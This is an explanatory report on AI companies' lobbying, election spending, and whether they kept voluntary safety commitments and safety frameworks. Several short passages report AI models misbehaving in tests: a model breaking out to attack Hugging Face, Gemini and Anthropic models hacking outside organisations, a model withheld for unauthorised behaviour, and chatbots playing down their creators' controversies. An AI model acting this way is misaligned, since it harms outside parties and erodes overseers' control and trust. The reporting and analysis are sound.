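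Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the threshold for blocking a model from Californian law. Thezvi objected that the Hugging Face attack would not have met that threshold. Cimino's statement partly answers this objection, because the draft would require a company to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. The government would have learned of the attack but could not have used it as grounds to block the model.

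Cimino's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the difference between Anthropic's principle and its first offer. Companies usually open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, but Anthropic gave up state audit rules in its opening draft and asked for less federal power than a bill already before the House would grant.

### Money for lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent nearly 60 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. The total does not show how much was spent on weakening rules, because it combines companies that disagreed. In 2025, for example, Anthropic opposed pre-emption while OpenAI supported it.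 Google, Meta and Microsoft lobby on many subjects besides AI, so their totals would be even harder to interpret.

Companies and executives gave much more to groups that try to influence elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by a group that wants stricter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million from AI companies and people in the industry by late September. The largest gifts with a clear connection to AI policy were these:

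| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | One national framework, light rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | The same |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | Stricter rules, no federal pre-emption |
| Meta | Its own two groups for state elections | $65 million, with $25 million later refunded | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |

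The figures for the first three donors come from Reuters. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Meta planned $20 million for a group in California and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project. The refund is less certain because the information comes from a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that thezvi quotes.

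Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, a group that was funded by the cryptocurrency industry and whose advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. Its main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress as a Democrat. The group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. One of Palantir's founders was a Leading the Future donor. The advertisements did not mention the group's real disagreement with Bores, which was over AI regulation.

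Bores lost the primary in June. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, and the pro-regulation group Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, and that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted donating.

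Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. One of these groups, Leading the Future, spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by its rival, Public First (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.

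Even candidates who win may not support the policies their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. It also supported Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, with $200,000. But blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

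The amounts spent are uncertain. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin counted $28.4 million in spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates, which still had a little over $20 million in the bank. Either the group raised and spent a great deal in the last three weeks, or the two counts include different things.

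### How the companies explain the donations

OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The distinction matters legally, and Brockman can hold political views that his company does not share. In a 2025 post he wrote that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". But he also signed the White House accord for OpenAI, and members of Congress know that he helps run the company. OpenAI employees pressed him to stop donating, evidently because they thought his donations affected the company. The gift is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's official policy and stronger evidence of what one of its leaders wants.

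Anthropic gave its money as a company, so it cannot make the same distinction. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that its contribution is restricted to policy education. That restriction has limited value, because money for education lets the recipient spend more of its other money on elections. The purpose of the gift fits Anthropic's public support for regulation but is in tension with the draft bill, because the company was funding a group that opposes federal pre-emption while asking Congress for some pre-emption.

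Meta also donated money as a company. Its political groups work in state elections, and state legislators write most of the AI laws that Meta wants Congress to override, so the donations fit its policy positions.

### Where statements and requests match

The companies' own requests give this picture, leaving aside what trade associations said for them:

| Company | Match | Conflict or tension | Too little evidence |
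|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047, the 2025 moratorium, SB 53, SB 315 | Its draft federal bill | EU AI Act, RAISE Act |
| OpenAI | SB 315, and the California bills it backed in 2026 | EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 in 2025 | Its request for federal rules |
| Google | Pre-emption | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, SB 53, SB 315 |
| Meta | EU AI Act, SB 1047, pre-emption | None clear | RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Microsoft | None clear | None clear | Most of these laws |
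| xAI | SB 1047, if Musk spoke for it | None clear | The other laws |

Consistency between a company's public statements and its lobbying is not necessarily to its credit. Meta's record is consistent partly because it promised less and has openly argued against strict rules. OpenAI's record is the least consistent. Between 2023 and 2025 it asked for strong regulation in general but resisted most of the specific rules legislators proposed. It began supporting SB 315 before the Hugging Face attack, so the resulting scandal cannot explain all of the later change in its position.

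Anthropic's public statements have matched its requests to lawmakers more often than OpenAI's have, including on the moratorium, where its position hurt it politically. The main exception is Anthropic's draft bill, and a revised text would show whether Cimino's explanation was right. OpenAI could settle the doubt about its position by endorsing a federal bill that lets someone outside the company stop a release.

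Smith's testimony shows that Microsoft opposed prior approval in 2025, but it is little evidence of the company's position on particular state laws. Google's and Meta's positions on the Illinois audits are also unclear, because TechNet's objection does not show what either company wanted.

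## How researchers measure the gap between safety statements and policy positions

A company's policy position can be hard to classify. One reader may call OpenAI's 2025 letter on SB 53 opposition, and another may call it support for a uniform standard. Researchers have looked for more systematic ways to compare what companies say about safety with what they do or ask for. Some have experts grade the companies, while others read company documents closely, compare documents with products, or compare two answers that the same organisation gave to one consultation.

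### Grading by experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies from the United States, China and France on 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

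A main finding is that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This finding is based on reviewers' written comments, not a score. The reviewers contrasted DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's public statements with Google's political activity, and Elon Musk's warnings with xAI's silence on most policy questions. At OpenAI, they pointed to its shifting positions on state laws and its connection to Leading the Future. The Google and xAI examples compare a person's statements with a company's conduct. The gap at Google may reflect disagreement inside the company rather than a company saying one thing and asking for another.

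The grades hardly reflect lobbying. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the area of information sharing. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but with equal weights lobbying would make up one sixtieth of a company's overall grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B minus for information sharing, behind only Anthropic, despite the gap the reviewers described.

The grading scale also rewards support for regulation more than consistency. To get an A for information sharing, a company has to advocate stronger safety standards both publicly and to legislators. A company that plays down the danger and opposes new rules would get a low grade, even though its statements match its policy positions.

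The Future of Life Institute's campaigning on AI risk affects what it measures. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they agreed.

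It does publish the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can check their work. For example, the reviewers said that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the evidence sheet recorded no public stance on the bill. All of the sheet's evidence about Google's position on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 comes from trade associations rather than Google itself.

### Close reading

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how companies talk about safety, which grades don't show. It covers 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and collected the top 25 results from each. Two of them drew up a list of themes and refined it by separately coding the same small samples. One of them then coded all 75 documents.

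Researchers found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would face consequences when a model harmed someone. Google warned about users trusting AI systems too much, and advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. It also compared its AI model tests to aircraft flight tests, although an aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval as well as a successful test.

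Safety statements and policy positions often appear in the same document. A company's post about how seriously it takes a danger may also ask for light rules. But De and colleagues did not compare the documents with lobbying records or with the companies' conduct, so their method can't show that a company contradicted itself. They also had no comparison group, such as ministries or charities, which might write about shared responsibility in much the same way. The idea that responsibility is shared is also partly true for a technology with so many uses.

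The researchers define safety to include equal access and social inclusion, so they may find a document too narrow even if it fully covers the danger it was written to address. Because a search engine selected the documents and one person coded most of them, another team might reach different conclusions.

### Comparing documents with products

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) tried to compare AI companies' statements with their products. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek's V3. They read the companies' websites, counted words in their technical reports, and asked each chatbot five questions about its training, such as how the developer had made sure it respected users' rights.

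Their most solid finding is that none of the four companies said on its website who among its staff, managers or directors was accountable for responsible AI. Other researchers can easily check this, and it fits what De and colleagues found about accountability.

The word count is much weaker evidence. The researchers searched for terms such as "safety", "fair" and "human rights" and found 391 uses in 97,854 words, or 0.4 percent, although the paper prints .004 percent. Almost half of the hits were for "safety" and related words, and none were for "human rights". The software also counted "account" as a form of "accountable", so a phrase like "take into account" could make a company look more responsible. More than half of DeepSeek's hits were for "open" and "openness", which may have nothing to do with responsibility in a report on a freely downloadable model.

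The comparison between documents and products also had gaps. For OpenAI, the researchers counted words in the GPT-4 report but questioned GPT-4o. xAI had not published a report in time. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that companies don't write technical reports to explain how responsible they are.

Asking the chatbots adds little, because a chatbot produces likely text and has no reliable knowledge of how its developer trained it. The researchers accept much of this objection but think the answers still reflect the developer's priorities. The answers may also flatter the developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) points out that every interaction with a chatbot is unique. Someone who repeated the questions might therefore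 get different answers.

*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports "significant gaps between corporate rhetoric and practice". The best example is privacy. All four chatbots said that their developers had trained them to protect it, but journalists found users' conversations with ChatGPT and Grok in search engine results. News reports revealed this gap between claims and conduct, not the questions put to the chatbots. Most of the study compares statements with other statements rather than with what companies did.

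### Comparing two answers from the same organisation

Between February 2020 and April 2021, the European Commission consulted the public on its plans for what became the AI Act. Companies, associations, public authorities and citizens could answer a survey and submit a text. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found 348 submissions with both. The survey asked how concerned respondents were about safety and rights, and how important they considered explainability, meaning that people can understand how an AI system reached its decision. The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to score each text from 0 to 5 on the same three topics.

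If the texts and the survey measured the same thing, respondents who reported more concern in the survey should also have had higher text scores. For safety, the correlation between the two was 0.029, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The survey answers on safety accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in the text scores. The correlations for rights and explainability were 0.176 and 0.097.

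The model read every text five times and gave almost identical scores each time, so it was not scoring at random. It seems to have measured something different from the survey. The researchers had asked it whether a text discussed safety risks, whereas the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. An association might write three pages arguing that existing product law already covers the safety risks of AI, and the model could give that text a high safety score even if the association was not worried at all. The researchers later had the model predict the survey answers instead, but the correlations stayed between 0.046 and 0.163.

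They then calculated a gap for each respondent:

G = text score − survey score

Each score is an average over the three topics. Before averaging, the researchers standardised the scores by expressing each one as a distance from the sample's average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). The paper doesn't give scores for individual associations, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that on every topic, texts scored 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and survey answers averaged 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.

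| One association | Safety | Rights | Explainability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | |
| Text score, standardised | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Survey answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Survey answer, standardised | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The association's gap is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. That was also the average gap for the 38 business associations in the study, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.33. The average for individual companies was 0.24, which could be due to chance. The average was −0.70 for the 15 public authorities and close to zero for nongovernmental organisations.

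Batzdorfer and Santagiustina describe business associations as more concerned in their texts than in the survey, but this is true only relative to the other respondents. On the original scale, the association in the example did not score higher in its text than in the survey. Its gap is positive because its text expressed more concern than most texts, while its survey answers expressed less than most survey answers. Standardising also makes the average gap for the whole sample zero, so if some groups have negative gaps, others must have positive ones.

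The researchers do not treat the gap as proof that associations exaggerate on purpose, because associations may have more expertise, follow different conventions when they write position papers, or understand the two tasks differently. They are less careful in an appendix, where they report that 6.9 percent of the model's annotations showed patterns "indicative of strategic communication", such as strong rhetoric with few specifics, although writers may also be vague because they know little about the subject.

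The study also doesn't compare public statements with private ones. The researchers collected both the texts and the survey answers from the Commission's website, so an association that wanted to impress the public had reason to be careful in both. Concern about AI is different from a policy position, because two associations could be equally worried about accidents but disagree about whether a new law would prevent them.

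### Submissions to US consultations

Studies of American consultations provide more detail about what organisations want. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its plan for AI and received 10,068. For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of them closely and used an AI model to sort all of them. They found that the technology industry generally wanted light regulation and federal pre-emption, while civil society groups stressed accountability, civil liberties and protection from harm. Few companies argued for safety rules. Anthropic was the main exception, and proposed requiring developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

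OpenAI and Meta emphasised speed and competition, while IBM and Microsoft wrote more about trust. Even so, IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits.

The machine sorting is less reliable than the close reading. The model put 9,318 comments under "civil society", a category that included individuals, companies outside the technology sector and all trade associations. Trade associations that lobby for technology companies therefore counted as civil society, which blurs the contrast that Carvão and colleagues wanted to draw. In a trial, two AI models agreed on about 85 percent of the labels for a comment's general outlook. The instructions also required the model to label a comment as national security if it stressed American leadership over other countries, even if it also discussed managing risks. This label hides the mixture of safety and competition that a researcher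 studying corporate messaging would want to see.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence in public comments rather than the opinions. It counts the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This weakens the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. Companies may still do so in meetings, which the count doesn't cover. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the sources.

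Finding citations was an easier task for the machine, because a citation is either in the text or it isn't. Tran and colleagues compared its results with documents that people had marked by hand, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations. Researchers have no comparable way to check a judgment about whether a company sincerely supports a rule.

### What a sound measure would need

A fair test would compare what a company says about a provision with what it asks for when lobbying on that same provision. If a company says it welcomes outside testing, researchers should look at what it requested on the clause that would require such testing. The company's position on the whole bill is a poor substitute, because it may oppose the bill for another reason. The people who code the documents should not know which company wrote them. A company that openly opposes a rule and also lobbies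 against it should count as consistent.

The statements and requests should also come from the same period. Altman's view of government approval changed between 2023 and 2025, so a researcher could find a match or a contradiction by choosing the year. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it missed OpenAI's request for compulsory federal rules in September and the leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October. These might have changed the reviewers' opinion of both companies.

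Private evidence, such as draft amendments, emails and notes of meetings, is the hardest to get, but it is likely to be more revealing than public letters, which companies know journalists and customers may read. Researchers can request some of it under freedom-of-information laws, as Tran and colleagues did for 146 comments that agencies had not published. Leaks are less suitable for comparing companies. Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill, but other companies may have circulated weaker drafts that nobody leaked, and a measure based on leaks would make those companies look more consistent than Anthropic. Researchers would need the same records for every company, such as all the correspondence that one legislator's office received about one bill.

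## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies signed safety commitments with governments at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Only four companies signed all three.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 2023 and 2024 | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft |
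| 2023 and 2026 | Nvidia |
| 2024 and 2026 | xAI |
| 2023 only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 2024 only | G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, FedScoop asked all sixteen whether they would continue (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to posts in which Sam Altman congratulated Trump.

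Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the sixteen companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it complied. The researchers ignored news reports and leaks.

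| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
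| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had also had the least time to meet its commitments. The average was 52 percent, according to the abstract Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

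The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. The abstract gives 17 percent for this commitment and the detailed results give 23 percent, but it ranks last either way. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. The lower figure is consistent with the researchers' statement that eleven companies scored zero.

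### How the researchers scored one promise

The companies promised to give access to model weights only to people whose jobs required it. A company earned the point only if it stated publicly that it restricted access to the weights. Restrictions on access to data or code did not count.

Anthropic's safety framework described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to the weights, so Anthropic got no point on that indicator. It got points on the other two indicators for weight security because it had described measures to protect the weights and a programme for detecting insider threats. That gave it two out of three, or 67 percent, for the whole commitment. OpenAI also scored 67 percent, getting the point for restricting access but not the one for insider threats.

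Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. A commitment to "protecting children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots.

Anthropic's zero therefore means that a reader of its documents could not rule out that it let every employee copy its most valuable asset. That would be surprising, and a zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise.

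### Why the scores may be too low or too high

Low scores for securing model weights may understate compliance. The companies promised public reports in only one of the eight commitments, and describing their security in detail could help thieves. Some signatories also had little to protect because they mostly used other companies' models. But for each indicator of weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse the others.

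Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated content. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way, and without those indicators its score would fall from 80 to 77 percent. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

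Ignoring news reports made the comparison fairer, since each company controlled what it published, but it left out some of the most damaging evidence. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

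Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that in mid-2024 most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The promise was loose enough to allow this. Some companies also judged themselves more leniently than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

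The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. People who stress outside enforcement would expect this, since they think companies keep the promises that require little of them.

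Hacking incidents in 2026 tested the promise to share information about dangerous capabilities. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that its models had hacked three organisations. Google's delay was a poor example of openness, but it did not clearly break the promise, because Google may have told officials privately before September and had promised in 2023 only to "work toward" sharing such information.

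### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul made a more specific promise, to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks from becoming intolerable.

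Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, in time for the deadline. xAI published a draft that month and a finished version in August. Williams and Freund (2026) counted twelve companies with frameworks. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, so at least four of them still had no framework a year after the deadline.

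Two of them were Mistral and Z.ai, which still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The institute's reviewers graded nine companies on their frameworks:

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | Describes its danger thresholds in words, without numbers |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Leaders can overrule the internal safety advisory group |
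| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Unclear who besides top executives could stop a release |
| Meta | Yes | C− | No procedure for auditing whether it follows the framework |
| xAI | Yes | D | Crossing a threshold has no set effect on a release |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | No | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | Yes | F | No published framework |

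Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F largely because of Chinese regulation, according to the institute. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the index penalises companies with open models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That may justify grading Mistral's products differently, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised. Meta was also releasing open models when it wrote a framework.

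Several frameworks have improved. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic's includes commitments to third-party audits. But the institute notes that the companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Most of the leading companies wrote a first framework because of the voluntary promise, but the law may have contributed as much as the promise to the later improvements.

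### Changes to the promises to pause

Stopping development of a dangerous model is the largest sacrifice a company can promise in a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally.

Anthropic's 2023 policy implied that the company would pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this from version 3.0 because it thought a pause would let less careful developers take the lead.

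**OpenAI.** In December 2023 OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if the danger remained "critical" after safeguards. Its April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the decision, and that it would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer uses them.

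**Meta.** In February 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The institute includes Meta among the four companies that retreated, but praises its newer framework for describing in more detail how Meta identifies risks.

These promises differed in strength from the start. Google DeepMind's always included an alternative to pausing. Anthropic's old policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system, and it has conditions that outsiders could partly check. Anthropic's change was the largest because its original promise had been the clearest.

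All of these companies changed their promises openly, by publishing their new frameworks. It is less clear whether the changes are compatible with what they signed in Seoul. Each company sets its own limits on risk and can raise them without breaking the Seoul commitments. But the companies also committed not to develop a model whose risks exceed those limits, and they made no exception for a competitor's behaviour. A company that developed such a model because a rival had done so would break that commitment.

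By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each proposal depended on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms they could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

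### The critics and the November 2026 statement

The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They object that a company set its limits when the dangerous models were still hypothetical, then loosened them as such models came closer. A promise that gives way just when it becomes hard to keep offers little protection. Axios notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI, so their view of how much the changes matter is predictable, but anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

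On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a public statement titled "MisAnthropic". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's "safety" branding with what the organisers consider a reckless attempt to build such systems. It also cites Anthropic's decision in February to drop the promise to pause unilaterally.

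The signatories disagree about much else. Those listed in Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*, include Nobel and Turing prize winners, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. Jezos presumably signed for some reason other than wanting Anthropic to pause. The range of names shows that distrust of Anthropic's image is widespread, but is weaker evidence that the signatories agree on what the company should have done.

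Anthropic's warnings and its research do not contradict each other, because it had said for years that dangerous AI was coming and that careful companies should be among those building it. The critics have a stronger case about the dropped promise, because Anthropic had presented its framework as a reason to trust it to build dangerous technology and then removed the part that would have required it to stop.

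### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have also delayed models at their own expense. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

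This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a product. OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release in October, while rivals were selling theirs, which critics who think safety work is only for show would not expect. But the decision came one day before OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, and two months after OpenAI had admitted to the attack on Hugging Face. Another incident would have been very bad for the company, so the case can't show whether OpenAI would stop a release when nobody was paying attention. OpenAI had also released the earlier Astra model although its testers could not determine whether it was safe.

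Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident was responsible and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In the meantime, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems that better protect model weights.

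Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rule should give staff time to examine a model before using it to help build the next one.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less impressive given how much Anthropic has sped up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to study its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its speed but stopped entirely for six weeks would still make about 77 percent more progress in a year than before.

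Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. Other news may have contributed, but the rise suggests that a short delay hurts a company's share price less than its executives might fear.

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it chose to delay anyway. The delay doesn't replace the promise, because Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends and nothing obliges it to do the same next time. Defenders can still say that the company never needed the promise to act carefully. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He also proposed blocking the training or release of any model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which is close to what Anthropic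 once promised to do by itself.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not. The accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

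1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

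The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The layers of checks resemble a bank's internal controls, which one group runs and others test. If the layers work, a manager who wanted to hide a problem would have to deceive several groups.

Some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Critics focused on what the accord lacks. It states no penalties, and Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky's objection that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that it also omits a slowdown in development, which Amodei and Altman had both endorsed two weeks earlier.

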